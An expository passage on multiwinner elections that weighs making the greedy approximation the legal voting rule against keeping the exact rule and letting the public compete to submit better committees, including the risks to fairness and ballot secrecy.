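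One option is to write the greedy algorithm into law. Greedy would then be the voting rule itself, not an approximation to another rule, and a committee with higher satisfaction would have no special claim to office. Faliszewski and colleagues point out in their paper on clustering that supporters would have to show that the algorithm is desirable in its own right. There is a reasonable case for it, since anyone with the ballots can repeat the count in seconds, adding seats never removes a member, and with approval ballots it guarantees justified representation. Its drawbacks include a near-certain seat for a centrist under Borda scores and the possibility that a single vote changes every member. The law would also have to specify how to break ties.

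The alternative is to keep the exact rule as the goal and open the search for the best committee to the public. The electoral commission publishes the ballots and its own result, and anyone can submit a better committee before a deadline. The best submission takes office. Faliszewski and colleagues expect the parties to invest heavily in the search, and argue that competition between at least two of them should keep the result fair.

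That argument has weak points. A party will look for a committee that contains many of its own members and is just good enough to beat the others. If many committees have nearly the same satisfaction, the party with the most computing power may gain seats by improving representation only negligibly. Publishing complete rankings also threatens the secret ballot, because 100 candidates can be ordered in so many ways that a voter could use an agreed order to prove to a vote buyer how they voted. However, the search can sometimes stop before the deadline, because greedy's marginal gains give an upper bound on the optimum, and a committee that reaches this bound is optimal.

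In their conference paper, Skowron and colleagues argue that approximation is easier to justify for a parliament than for a single winner, because a nearly optimal parliament represents society almost as well as an optimal one. This is persuasive for voters, at least on average, but less so for a candidate who loses a seat they would have won under the exact rule. The problem hardly arises for recommendations, since nobody has a right to be on the list and a good suggestion is useful even if a better one exists.

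Incomplete ballots weaken the objection further. If voters rank just a few candidates, even an exact algorithm maximizes only an estimate of their satisfaction, so a rival committee that scores slightly higher on that estimate may not be better for them.
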